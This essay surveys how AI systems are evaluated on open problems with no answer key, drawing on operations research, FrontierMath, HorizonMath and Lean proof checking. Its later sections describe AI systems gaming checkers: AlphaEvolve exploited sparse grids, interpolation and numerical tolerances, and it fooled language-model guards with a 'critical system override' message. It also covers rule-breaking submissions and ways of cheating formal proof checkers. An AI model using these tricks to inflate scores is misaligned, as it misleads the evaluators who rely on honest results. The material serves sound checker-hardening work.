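# Evaluating AI systems on open-ended problems where no correct answer is known

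## What changes when the right answer is unknown

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to several AI systems under the same conditions to compare them. Most benchmarks come with an answer key, and graders check responses against it. But people increasingly give AI systems work for which nobody has an answer key. A firm may want the cheapest delivery plan for 2,000 addresses, a mathematician may want a proof of a conjecture that could turn out to be false, and a laboratory may want a research project whose worth only other researchers can assess. Evaluating such work is partly an old problem, since researchers in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning routes, schedules and loads, have for decades compared methods on problems whose best answer nobody knows.

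### What an answer key provides

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics questions from the research organisation Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a system submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and it earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Accuracy is the average of those points, and it means the same thing for every system. The maximum is 100%, so a reader can see how much room for improvement remains. Somebody also had to work out each answer to create the answer key, which is evidence that the questions can be solved, so a failure can be attributed to the system rather than the question.

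That evidence is only as reliable as the answer key. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the collection. Still, a careful reader can find and fix an error in a key.

Without an answer key, accuracy is meaningless on many tasks. Delivery plans, for example, can be compared by cost but not marked correct or incorrect, so the evaluator has to choose what to measure them against. The best possible score is also unknown. CO-Bench, a set of 36 optimisation problems for AI agents, compares each solution with a reference value on file. A score of 1 means that the system matched the reference, and a score above 1 means that it improved on the best result recorded so far (*SpecEvo*, 2026). A system that scores 1.02 has beaten the record, but it is unknown whether a higher score is possible.

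When no correct answer is known, evaluators may also not know whether the task can be done, which is easy to overlook. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, discusses an earlier set of 50 unsolved mathematics problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose makers estimate that 10–40% of them are unsolvable in the required form. On that estimate, a perfect system would score between 60% and 90%, so an evaluator could not tell whether a system that scored 60% was perfect or mediocre.

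### A delivery round with six customers

A small delivery problem can illustrate the vocabulary that operations research developed for this situation. A depot has two vans that hold three parcels each, and six customers are waiting for one parcel each. The streets form a grid, so the drive between two points is the distance east or west plus the distance north or south. The customers live at A (2, 1), B (1, 3), C (7, 2), D (8, 2), E (1, 8) and F (2, 8), measured in kilometres east and north of the depot. The vans must deliver every parcel and return to the depot, driving the shortest possible total distance.

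Planning routes for vans with limited capacity is a problem called capacitated vehicle routing. A particular set of six addresses and two vans is one instance of it. In *Benchmarking in Optimization*, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) urge researchers to distinguish a problem from its instances, because a method that does well on the instances tested may do badly on others.

A feasible solution is a plan that breaks none of the constraints. One van could visit all six customers in a loop of 32 km, which is shorter than any plan with two vans, but the six parcels would exceed its capacity. That plan is infeasible, so its length does not matter. Feasible plans are ranked by their total distance, which is called the objective value. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of innovation by AI agents, expresses the same rule as a product, V(s) = C(s) · R(s), where C(s) is 1 if the solution s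 is feasible and 0 if not, and R(s) measures how well a feasible solution meets the objective.

A dispatcher might send the first van to the nearest customer, then to the nearest one still waiting, and so on until it has no parcels left, and then do the same with the second van. This is a heuristic, a method that looks for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. It does rather badly here, because the first van serves A, B and E in 20 km but leaves the second with C and D in the east and F in the north, which takes 32 km. The total is 52 km. Suppose a colleague has already published a 42 km plan, with A, E and F in one van and B, C and D in the other. That plan is the best-known solution until somebody publishes a shorter one.

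It is not the best possible. With six customers, a person can list every feasible plan by hand. There are 90, counting a loop and its reverse as one. The optimum is the shortest of these, a 40 km plan that puts A, C and D in one van and B, E and F in the other.

When there are too many plans to list, a lower bound can still narrow the range of possible answers. A van with three customers must drive at least to the farthest one and back. That is at least twice the customers' average distance from the depot, or two-thirds of the sum of those distances. The total for both vans is therefore at least two-thirds of the sum of all six distances. That sum is 45 km, so no feasible plan can be shorter than 30 km.

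The gap is the relative distance between a solution's value and whatever the evaluator measures it against. For the dispatcher's plan and the best-known solution it is (52 − 42) / 42, or about 24%. The figure depends heavily on the choice:

| Measured against | Value | Gap of the 52 km plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known solution | 42 km | 24% |
| Optimum | 40 km | 30% |
| Bound | 30 km | 73% |

The middle row is usually missing for a large instance. An evaluator who has only the 42 and the 30 knows that the optimum is between 30 and 42, inclusive. The published plan might be optimal, or a better one might reduce the driving by more than a quarter.

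Listing every plan becomes impractical even for small problems. With 30 customers and ten vans of the same size, there are about 7 × 10²² feasible plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than two million years. Exact methods instead split the plans into groups, compute a bound for each group, and discard any group whose bound is worse than a plan already found. But vehicle routing is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable on every instance as instances grow. On hard instances, the bounds rule out too few groups, and the number left to examine keeps growing. Exact methods have improved, but slowly. According to *Reinforcement Learning to Solve NP-hard Problems* (2022), early ones could handle up to 50 customers, and a later combination of two techniques reached 135 locations. *Learning to Deliver*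 (2024) reports that a more recent method handles up to 360 customers; for instances with more than 10,000, it can cite only best-known solutions. *Learning to repeatedly solve routing problems* (2022) notes that even instances with a few hundred customers remain difficult to solve to optimality.

### The already-solved testbed

Operations research met this difficulty early because its problems came from businesses, which also determined their size. Dantzig and Ramser posed vehicle routing in 1959 as the "truck dispatching problem", according to the survey *Operational Research* (2023), which describes it as much harder than the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a list of cities. Companies have to send out their trucks even if nobody has found the best routes. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues list scheduling, container packing, chemical plant control and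 protein folding among the other practical problems whose optimum is unknown. The field did have the advantage that anyone could compare two routing plans without knowing the best one, by adding up the kilometres in each.

Researchers were tempted to test heuristics only on instances whose optimal solutions were already in the literature, because the optimum is the most desirable standard for judging a heuristic. *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* (Johnson, 2001) calls this "the already-solved testbed" and lists it among Johnson's pet peeves. A major reason for using heuristics is that the optimum is too hard to find on many instances, so such tests leave out the cases heuristics are meant for.

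A defender can reply that a heuristic is also much faster than an exact method, so easy instances still show how much quality it gives up for speed. Johnson accepts the logic but answers that most of the papers in question copied the optima from earlier work and never seriously compared running times. The nontrivial instances with known optima are also mostly small, so they cannot show how a heuristic performs as instances grow. Constructing large instances around an optimum chosen in advance doesn't help much, because these tend to be narrow and artificial. Solved instances are still useful, because they can reveal that a method is bad and they give the exact gap between its solution and the optimum. Johnson objects to testing only on them, and the same guide discusses several standards of comparison that don't require the optimum.

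AI benchmarks with answer keys are limited to questions that people can already answer, and during 2026 this limit became hard to ignore. A typical FrontierMath question takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Yet *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already declared that the usual benchmark, made of text-only, easily graded questions that an expert can answer, was obsolete. One remedy it proposed was to set tasks that no human knows how to do.

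First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, takes a middle course by using problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not published. Every problem is therefore known to be solvable, but systems can still reach the maximum score. In October 2026, the best system solved nine of the ten problems, and every problem was solved by at least one system.

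AI systems were also solving problems that had no answer key, an ability that a test made up only of questions with known answers cannot measure. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had put to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42% come with a complete computer-checkable proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 17 problems as solved by 29 October, out of 68 that were open in August 2026 and that a specialist had picked for interest and difficulty. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

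### Scored, settled and judged tasks

An evaluator without an answer key can still run some checks on a submission. Which checks are possible depends on how much a program can determine about the submission.

In a scored task, such as packing shapes, planning delivery routes or speeding up code, a program checks that the submission is valid and then gives it a number. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects 156 computer science problems of this type. In one of them, a system must write a program that packs a set of block shapes into as small a grid as possible. The checker runs the program, rejects the packing if any shapes overlap or stick out of the grid, and otherwise records the density, the share of the grid that the shapes fill. A human expert reached 87% and GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, reached 47%. Nobody knows the best possible density, so these scores show which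 packing is better but not how much 87% could be improved. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to programming contest problems in areas such as package delivery, crew scheduling and factory planning.

In a settled task, a program can check whether an answer is correct. The clearest example is a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it one day after its release. Experts had vetted the short statement of the theorem, and several independent programs checked that the proof establishes it.

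A computer can also quickly check an explicit construction, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties, even when it is very hard to find. A "no" is less informative than a "yes" here because the object may not exist, in which case, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the task is unsolvable. When the task is to write a formal proof, the evaluator can also accept a proof that the conjecture is false, so a false conjecture is still a fair question, though in principle a conjecture might be neither provable nor refutable from Lean's axioms. Neither format gives partial credit, so a system that was one lemma short receives the same "no" as a system that got nowhere.

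In a judged task, no program can decide the grade, so a person or another model assigns it. A research paper is the standard example. The proofs in First Proof are written in ordinary mathematical prose, and thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade them for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. Grading exposition and attribution revealed weaknesses that a proof checker would have missed. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. ProofCouncil, the system that solved nine, received negative average marks for exposition on a third of its responses.

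The same question can become different kinds of task, depending on how it is posed. A conjecture stated in Lean is a settled task, while the same conjecture with a request for a proof in prose is a judged one. Mang and colleagues asked doctoral students for unsolved questions from their own research and had each one turned into a task that a program scores from 0 to 100. Conversions like this make grading consistent, but each one misses some good work. A program that scores speed gives no credit for an idea that is original but slow, and a system that finds a correct argument but cannot express it in Lean scores zero.

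## Stating the problem and building the checker

A program can grade a task only if the task is stated exactly. Most open questions are stated more loosely, because the people who worked on them knew what they meant. The evaluator therefore has to write an exact statement, settle the conventions, write the checker, try to fool it, and decide what a pass proves. Mistakes are easy to miss because there is no answer key to check the scores against.

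### Writing an exact statement

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, whose website collects the problems, had to work out the most sensible version of each ambiguous one. The version chosen can change the result. Problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, which mathematicians define in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that an AI agent disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, and that it remains open under a third. An evaluator who had not chosen a definition in advance could have recorded a proof, a disproof or a failure.

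The question also needs a form that the checker can handle. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have ruled out every answer except 5, 6 and 7. FrontierMath Erdős accepts only proofs and disproofs, not numbers, so it lists three conjectures, one for each possible answer. The checker can handle these, but a system that proved one of them could immediately disprove the other two and score three times for one discovery.

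### Fixing the conventions

Researchers can disagree about how to measure a solution even when the instance is described exactly. SINTEF's *1000 customers*, a page kept by a Norwegian research institute, lists the best-known solutions for 60 vehicle routing instances, each with 1,000 customers who accept deliveries only within certain time windows. SINTEF ranks solutions first by number of vehicles, then by total distance, and calculates distances and times with double precision, about 16 significant digits. Exact methods usually minimise distance alone and use whole numbers or a few decimals. SINTEF warns that the two sets of results are "not directly comparable".

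The order of the objectives matters most. For one of these instances, the best-known solution uses 90 vehicles and covers a distance of 40,318.03. A plan with 91 vehicles and a distance of 40,000 would be worse by SINTEF's rule but better by the rule used in exact methods. Neither rule is wrong, since a firm that has to buy the vehicles will prefer SINTEF's and a firm that already owns plenty may prefer the other.

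Small rounding differences add up over a whole plan. A plan with 90 vehicles and 1,000 customers contains 1,090 drives, because each vehicle also returns to the depot. If a program drops the fraction from every distance, it removes about half a unit per drive, or 545 units in all, which makes the same plan look about 1.4% shorter. Rounding can also change which plans are feasible. Suppose a customer's window closes at time 100 and the vehicle arrives at 100.4. The plan breaks a constraint under double precision, but it is legal if the program rounds travel times down. Two groups that round differently could publish different records for the same customers, and both could be right under their own conventions.

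SINTEF deals with this by stating its conventions at the top of the page and running the detailed solutions through its own checker. An AI evaluation should do the same, and give the conventions to the system as well as to the reader. Otherwise, the evaluation partly measures whether the system guessed the conventions.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

For some unsolved problems, a proposed solution is easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Until August 2026, nobody had found one with 668 rows. The number of ways to fill a grid of that size has more than 134,000 digits, so a program can't try them all. But checking a proposed grid means comparing only 222,778 pairs of rows, or about 150 million pairs of entries, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

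Researchers use the term "generator–verifier gap" for this difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it. The gap lets an evaluator grade an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Every task in FrontierMath: Open Problems has such a gap and its own custom checker. The benchmark began in early 2026 with a pilot of 14 problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, and grew to 50 in July.

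Many mathematicians want a construction that works for every whole number, but no program can test every case. Epoch AI therefore asks for an algorithm that takes a number and returns the construction for it. The checker runs the algorithm on challenge numbers that have no known construction and are too large for brute-force search. Success is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but it isn't proof.

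Solutions also differ in importance, so the benchmark sorts its problems into four tiers, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines by how mathematicians would react:

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as typical output |
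| Major advance | The typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know |

These are opinions about results that do not exist yet. Bloom, who sits on the editorial board, observes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that tastes differ widely even within the board. The lower boundary is unstable, as the first problem that AI solved shows. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Will Brian, who contributed the problem, a question about hypergraphs, had placed it in the lowest tier and planned to write up the solution for publication. Some months later Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough.

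The checkers have had flaws too. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI removed two problems on 31 July 2026 because their checkers could miss correct solutions. One problem was to find a surface with many singular points. The other, which had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough, was to find an algorithm that decides whether a single crossing change is enough to untie a knot. Epoch AI tests its checkers on variants of the problems that have known solutions and reviews the code, but a solution to an open problem may take a form that nobody anticipated when writing the checker.

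False rejections deserve more attention than they get. A mathematician will probably catch a false pass on an open problem, because Epoch AI updates its main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution. Rejected submissions get no such review, so a correct solution that the checker rejects may never be noticed.

A failure may also mean that the task is unsolvable, because the object does not exist or is too large for the checker to handle. Epoch AI asked contributors for problems that they thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, but many gave figures between 50% and 80% and were very unsure of them. Overall, an estimated 10–40% of the 50 problems, or five to 20, are unsolvable. Epoch AI excluded tasks that mathematicians generally believe to be impossible but kept some on which they have no settled view, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré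 conjecture in four dimensions. In September 2026 it dropped another problem after losing confidence that a small enough counterexample existed.

Epoch AI argues that such tasks do little harm if readers draw the right kind of conclusion, for example that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but has not yet made a major advance. The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, but the second is weaker, because a tier could remain unsolved if most of its tasks were impossible.

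Epoch AI removes solved problems from the benchmark and reports no percentage score. By late November 2026, at least three of its listed problems had been solved with the help of AI. One was the hypergraph problem. For another, a team of three people and Anthropic's model Claude found a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. For a third, a team constructed a polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23, but could not cleanly separate its own reasoning from the AI's.

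The benchmark's largest limitation is that it leaves out most open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority call for a proof of a general statement, which a short program cannot test. Epoch AI acknowledges that its problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory and may miss "theory building", the invention of new concepts. It also raises the possibility that AI systems are unusually good at problems that are easy to check. If so, progress on this benchmark would overstate progress in the rest of mathematics.

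### Matching a number to 20 digits

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark that relies on the same gap but whose checkers are public. It has 113 problems, including ten already solved ones used for calibration. The problems fall into three classes. In a bound-improvement problem, the system must beat the best published construction. In an existence problem, it must produce an object that nobody has found, such as three mutually orthogonal 10 × 10 Latin squares. For both of these classes, a program can check every required property.

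The third class asks for a closed form, a finite formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. One of these numbers is the value of a complicated integral, about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The checker evaluates the formula and compares it with a reference value that a computer has calculated from the integral. It normally requires 20 matching digits, or fewer if the reference is less precise. This formula matches to 140.

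An unrelated formula is very unlikely to match the reference to 20 digits. The more serious problem is that a system can produce the right digits without finding a formula, by calculating the integral numerically or pasting in a long decimal. Wang and colleagues therefore have a language model read each submission and reject any that uses forbidden operations, including numerical integration, root-finding and hard-coded constants. They also show at most five significant figures in the prompt, to discourage systems from fitting a formula to the answer. This is a weak safeguard against a system that can run code, because the system can calculate more digits from the definition in the prompt.

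OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding tool Codex, solved ten problems, and another 50 of its submissions passed the numerical test but broke the rules. Without the filter, its score would have been about six times as high. The same model in a different configuration got the best result, solving 13 of the 113 problems, including seven calibration problems and six of the 103 unsolved ones.

Four of the six are closed forms, which passed because their digits matched, and the other two are constructions that beat published results. Experts have since verified all six. Wang and colleagues say that a closed form that has passed only the automatic check is best regarded as a strong conjecture. They also concede that the language model may miss a subtle loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate formula.

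### Checking by formal proof

A proof in Lean avoids several of these difficulties. People and AI systems usually write short commands called tactics instead of writing out every logical step. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof against fixed rules of logic. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The evaluator therefore has to trust the kernel but not the thousands of lines of code around it, as long as the kernel checks the finished proof and the proof is of the right theorem.

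An AI system under pressure to score may interfere with both conditions. Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, is designed on the assumption that the submitter is trying to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom, who use it for FrontierMath Erdős, describe how it handles each kind of attack.

A submission may prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture. More subtly, it may keep the wording but redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Comparator requires the submitted statement and every definition it depends on to be identical to those in a trusted copy.

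A submission may also assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean lets users declare new axioms and write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Comparator lists the axioms that the final theorem depends on and permits only Lean's three standard ones. This check also rejects proofs that rely on "sorry", which introduces its own axiom.

Finally, a submission may bypass the kernel. One of Lean's options switches off kernel checking, and code inside a submission can insert an unchecked result. Comparator therefore replays the entire proof through the kernel instead of relying on the result of the submission's own compilation. It also compiles the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment with very limited permissions, because Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

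None of this establishes whether the trusted statement expresses the original problem. Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so the obvious-looking claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n is false in Lean, because for n = 0 it reduces to 0 < 0. A similar slip in the formal statement of a famous conjecture would let a system "disprove" it in one line. Bloom reviewed each of the 18 statements that an automatic translation pipeline produced for FrontierMath Erdős, but results can arrive faster than people can review the statements. Four days after OpenAI released its 372 results, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

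Requiring formal proof lets the benchmark include general statements and conjectures that turn out to be false, but the system has to formalise its argument as well as find it. If a correct argument relies on standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, the system has to formalise those too, which can take more work than the argument itself and use up the budget. Mathlib also lacks the definitions needed to state the questions in some fields. A proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem earns no credit, although mathematicians may regard it as a conclusive result on the conjecture.

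Epoch AI chose bespoke checkers over Lean for its Open Problems partly because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to formalise, and because it worried that AI systems might exploit obscure bugs in Lean. The first argument still has force, but it gets weaker each month as AI systems become better at formalising. The second seems weaker now, because bespoke checkers have turned out to have many faults too.

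### Attacking the checker

A search procedure that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scorers will tend to find and exploit gaps in the rules that an honest person might ignore. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works this way. A language model writes variations of a program, an evaluator scores each one, and the best become the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up.

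A common fault is checking a condition at a limited number of points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the checker tests it only at whole numbers. The function (x − 2)(x − 3) passes because it is zero at 2 and 3 and positive at every other whole number, yet it is −0.25 at 2.5. A finer grid makes such a dip harder to hide but doesn't rule it out.

A more elaborate case was discovered only because the optimum was already known. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find the smallest possible number of triangles in a graph for each density of edges. The true answer is a curve that bulges upwards between a series of corners. AlphaEvolve submitted points, and the checker joined them with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. A straight line between two points on the same bulge runs below the curve,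 so AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible and obtained an area smaller than the proved minimum.

The repaired checker uses a known inequality that limits how quickly the curve can rise. From each point, it draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The region under all these lines always contains the region under the true curve, so any error now makes the score worse. With this checker, the system converged on the correct answer. Johnson objects to using already-solved problems to compare heuristics, but they are very useful for testing a checker, because an impossible score immediately reveals a fault.

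Making errors count against the submission is a good general rule. Georgiev and colleagues followed it when they looked for the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They represented the object as a cloud of small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimated the volume at 1.84 but could guarantee only 1.81. Even the guaranteed figure exceeds their estimates for the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

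A system can also exploit a checker by manipulating a language model inside it. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, played by cheap language models, to find a prize of $110. It soon found a logically perfect strategy, but the guards misunderstood the questions and the average winnings were only $83. After many rewordings, it found a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110 every time. The model that screens HorizonMath submissions also reads text written by the tested system, so an evaluator should try this kind of attack on it.

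Numerical tolerances are the most common weakness. Computers round decimals, so a checker that demands exact contact between shapes may reject valid solutions, and programmers therefore often allow tiny violations. This matters in one of AlphaEvolve's problems, which is to place circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that they do not overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

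The optimum for two circles is easy to work out. Let S be the sum of their radii. If both circles lie inside the square, their centres are at most √2 · (1 − S) apart. If they do not overlap, their centres are at least S apart. So S cannot exceed √2 · (1 − S), which means S is at most 2 − √2, or about 0.58578644. Two touching circles in opposite corners reach this value.

Suppose the checker allows circles to overlap, or to extend beyond the square, by up to 0.000001. A system takes the optimal packing and enlarges each radius by 0.0000004. The circles now overlap by 0.0000008 and extend beyond the square by 0.0000004, so the checker accepts them. The score is 0.58578724, which is higher than any legal packing can achieve.

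Here we can detect the error because the maximum has been proved. No proved maximum is available for 26 circles, a case in which AlphaEvolve improved on the published record. Anyone could copy the record packing, enlarge every radius by 0.0000004, and raise the sum by about 0.00001 without searching for a better packing. Later work has refined AlphaEvolve's packing in the later decimal places, so a false gain of that size could easily pass for a new record.

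The evaluator can remove the tolerance. The submitted coordinates and radii are finite decimals, so a program can use exact fractions to compare the squared distance between two centres with the square of the sum of their radii. The evaluator can also shrink every radius until the packing is legal and score the result, which in the two-circle example brings the sum back to 0.58578644. For a packing task with a single radius, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a still simpler design, in which the system submits only the centres and the harness computes the radius, so the system cannot claim one that is too large.

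A loose checker may still be useful during a search because it is fast, but publishing its score would be a mistake. Georgiev and colleagues used a coarse grid to guide AlphaEvolve on one problem about polynomials, then tested the results on finer grids.

### Deciding what a pass proves

A sound checker verifies only what it tests, which may be less than the whole problem. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and asked for a method that works on a square grid of any size. They scored it only on grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those sizes, but one of its programs gave inconsistent results on other sizes. An algorithm that passes on a set of challenge numbers could likewise be unreliable on other numbers, so the evaluator should choose numbers that have no special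 property in common.

Results at limited sizes can also mislead about long-run behaviour. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve constructed sets of numbers that were slightly smaller than the best-known growth rate would suggest. The researchers analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would be negligible for very large ones. The scores were correct but were not evidence of a better growth rate.

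Sometimes a checker has to allow a tolerance, and a solution that passes is then only a candidate. For example, a spherical design is a set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set if its total error was below 0.00000001, and several of their sets have fewer points than any previously known. But a tiny error does not guarantee that an exact design exists nearby. Georgiev and colleagues suggest a computer-assisted proof as the next step, using a program that bounds its own rounding errors to show that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one.

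There is no such doubt about a construction that passes an exact check. A legal packing with a larger sum of radii is better, regardless of who found it or how strange the method was.

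## Choosing problems that differ from one another

The choice of instances can decide which method ranks highest, even when every instance has a sound checker. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues want a test set to have two properties, either of which can be present without the other. It should be diverse, because an instance that is hard for one method may be easy for another. It should also be representative, so that it contains the difficulties typical of the cases people care about.

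The "no free lunch" theorems, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, give a theoretical reason to expect rankings to depend on the instances. They show, roughly, that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective function, so a method that is better on some problems must be worse on others. Culberson objected in 1998 that the theorems strictly apply only to arbitrary problems, and that the ones people want to solve have far more structure. Comparing methods is therefore still useful, but anyone who claims that one method beats another should specify on which instances.

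### Thousands of cities or 53

Johnson gives an example from the asymmetric travelling salesman problem, in which the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. The easiest way to make an instance is to fill a table of distances with random whole numbers between 1 and the number of cities. Some researchers reported that their programs found optimal tours for random instances with many thousands of cities, but the same programs had great difficulty with structured instances of 53 cities or fewer from TSPLIB, a standard library.

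The random instances are easy because a computer can quickly find a good lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. It chooses one road out of every city and one road into it, with the smallest total length, without requiring the roads to form a single tour. This is called the assignment problem. Because the chosen roads may form several separate loops, their total length is a lower bound on the shortest tour. In large random tables the shortest tour is likely to be exactly as long as this bound, which leaves an exact method little to rule out. In structured instances the two lengths usually differ.

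Real instances also have drawbacks. An evaluator can't change one property of a real instance while holding the rest fixed, and old instances become too easy. Johnson has seen several papers that carefully ranked algorithms by speed although no run took longer than a second. A generator can produce instances of any size and vary one property at a time. Johnson therefore recommends using random instances with realistic structure, along with real ones to check whether the random results predict performance on real problems.

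That check is necessary because it is hard to tell from a generator whether its instances are realistic. Cities scattered at random over a square do seem to be a fair guide to practice for the ordinary travelling salesman problem. Difficulty isn't a reliable sign of realism. Researchers found that random logic formulas are hardest to solve when they have about 4.24 clauses per variable. Johnson complains that such formulas then took over much of the experimental work, although it was unclear whether studying them taught anything about the formulas that arise in applications.

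### Rebuilding the vehicle routing benchmark

Uchoa, Pecin and colleagues argued in *New Benchmark Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* that poor test sets were holding back research on the delivery problem described earlier. Researchers on exact methods had long used 95 instances, 90 of them with at most 100 customers, and had by then solved them all. Researchers on heuristics used a different classic set, and most of the recent methods found the best-known solution to nearly every instance. As early as 1995, two researchers had published solutions to that set that turned out to be optimal for all but one instance, where they were 0.012% off.

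A newer set of problems, with up to 483 customers, could still separate good heuristics from better ones, but it was artificial. Its customers were arranged in concentric circles, squares or six-pointed stars, so rotating or flipping a plan could produce another of the same length. The set was also too uniform, with none of the customer clusters that towns produce.

Uchoa and colleagues replaced these with 100 instances, known as the X set, on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. They varied five attributes:

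| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of customers | 100 to 1,000 |
| Depot | Centre, corner or random point |
| Customers | Scattered, clustered, or half of each |
| Demand | Seven patterns, such as equal orders, or many small orders and a few large ones |
| Average customers per route | About 3 to 25 |

To make clusters, the generator places three to eight "seed" customers at random and makes other customers more likely to appear near them. When seeds are close together, their clusters merge into one large cluster, as neighbouring towns grow into a city.

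Three depot positions, three customer layouts and seven demand patterns give 63 combinations, before size or route length is varied. Testing every combination at several sizes would need a huge set of instances, and Uchoa and colleagues wanted one small enough for researchers to report every result. So they balanced each attribute separately. Starting with the smallest instances, they assigned the three depot positions in random order to each successive group of three, and they did much the same for customers and demand. They also divided route lengths into five classes and took one length from each class for every five instances. A researcher who can run only the smaller instances therefore still gets a balanced set.

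Route length is included because some methods suit short routes and others suit long ones. Uchoa and colleagues tested two leading heuristics, ILS-SP, which repeatedly disturbs and repairs a solution, and UHGS, which combines pairs of solutions. On an instance with 468 customers and about 3.4 per route, ILS-SP's average result was 0.12% above the best-known solution and UHGS's was 0.32% above it. On an instance with 512 customers and about 24.4 per route, ILS-SP's average was 0.96% above and UHGS's was 0.40% above. The two instances also differ in depot position and demand, so they don't isolate the effect of route length. Still, replacing a test set of instances like the first with one of instances like the second would have reversed the ranking.

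The X set of vehicle routing problems is diverse, but a system's average score on it doesn't predict how well the system will do for a particular firm. About a third of the instances have the depot in a corner to balance the design, not to reflect how often firms put depots there. For a firm with long routes, the results on long-route instances are more relevant than the average. A firm with more than 1,000 customers needs larger instances, which the newer XL set provides.

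### Mapping where each method wins

Uchoa and colleagues chose their attributes from experience. Instance space analysis, which Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, explain with a case study, uses test results to find out which attributes matter. The case study is about university timetables. A competition in 2007 used 21 real instances from the University of Udine, and two of the best entries were a simulated annealing program, SACP, and a tabu search program, TSCS. Smith-Miles and Muñoz compared the two on those instances and on thousands of generated ones, some purely random and some adjusted to resemble real timetables and to separate the two programs:

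| Source | SACP better | TSCS better | Tied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 475 | 957 | 3,060 | 4,492 |
| Adjusted | 1,613 | 1,442 | 631 | 3,686 |
| Udine | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| All | 2,096 | 2,409 | 3,694 | 8,199 |

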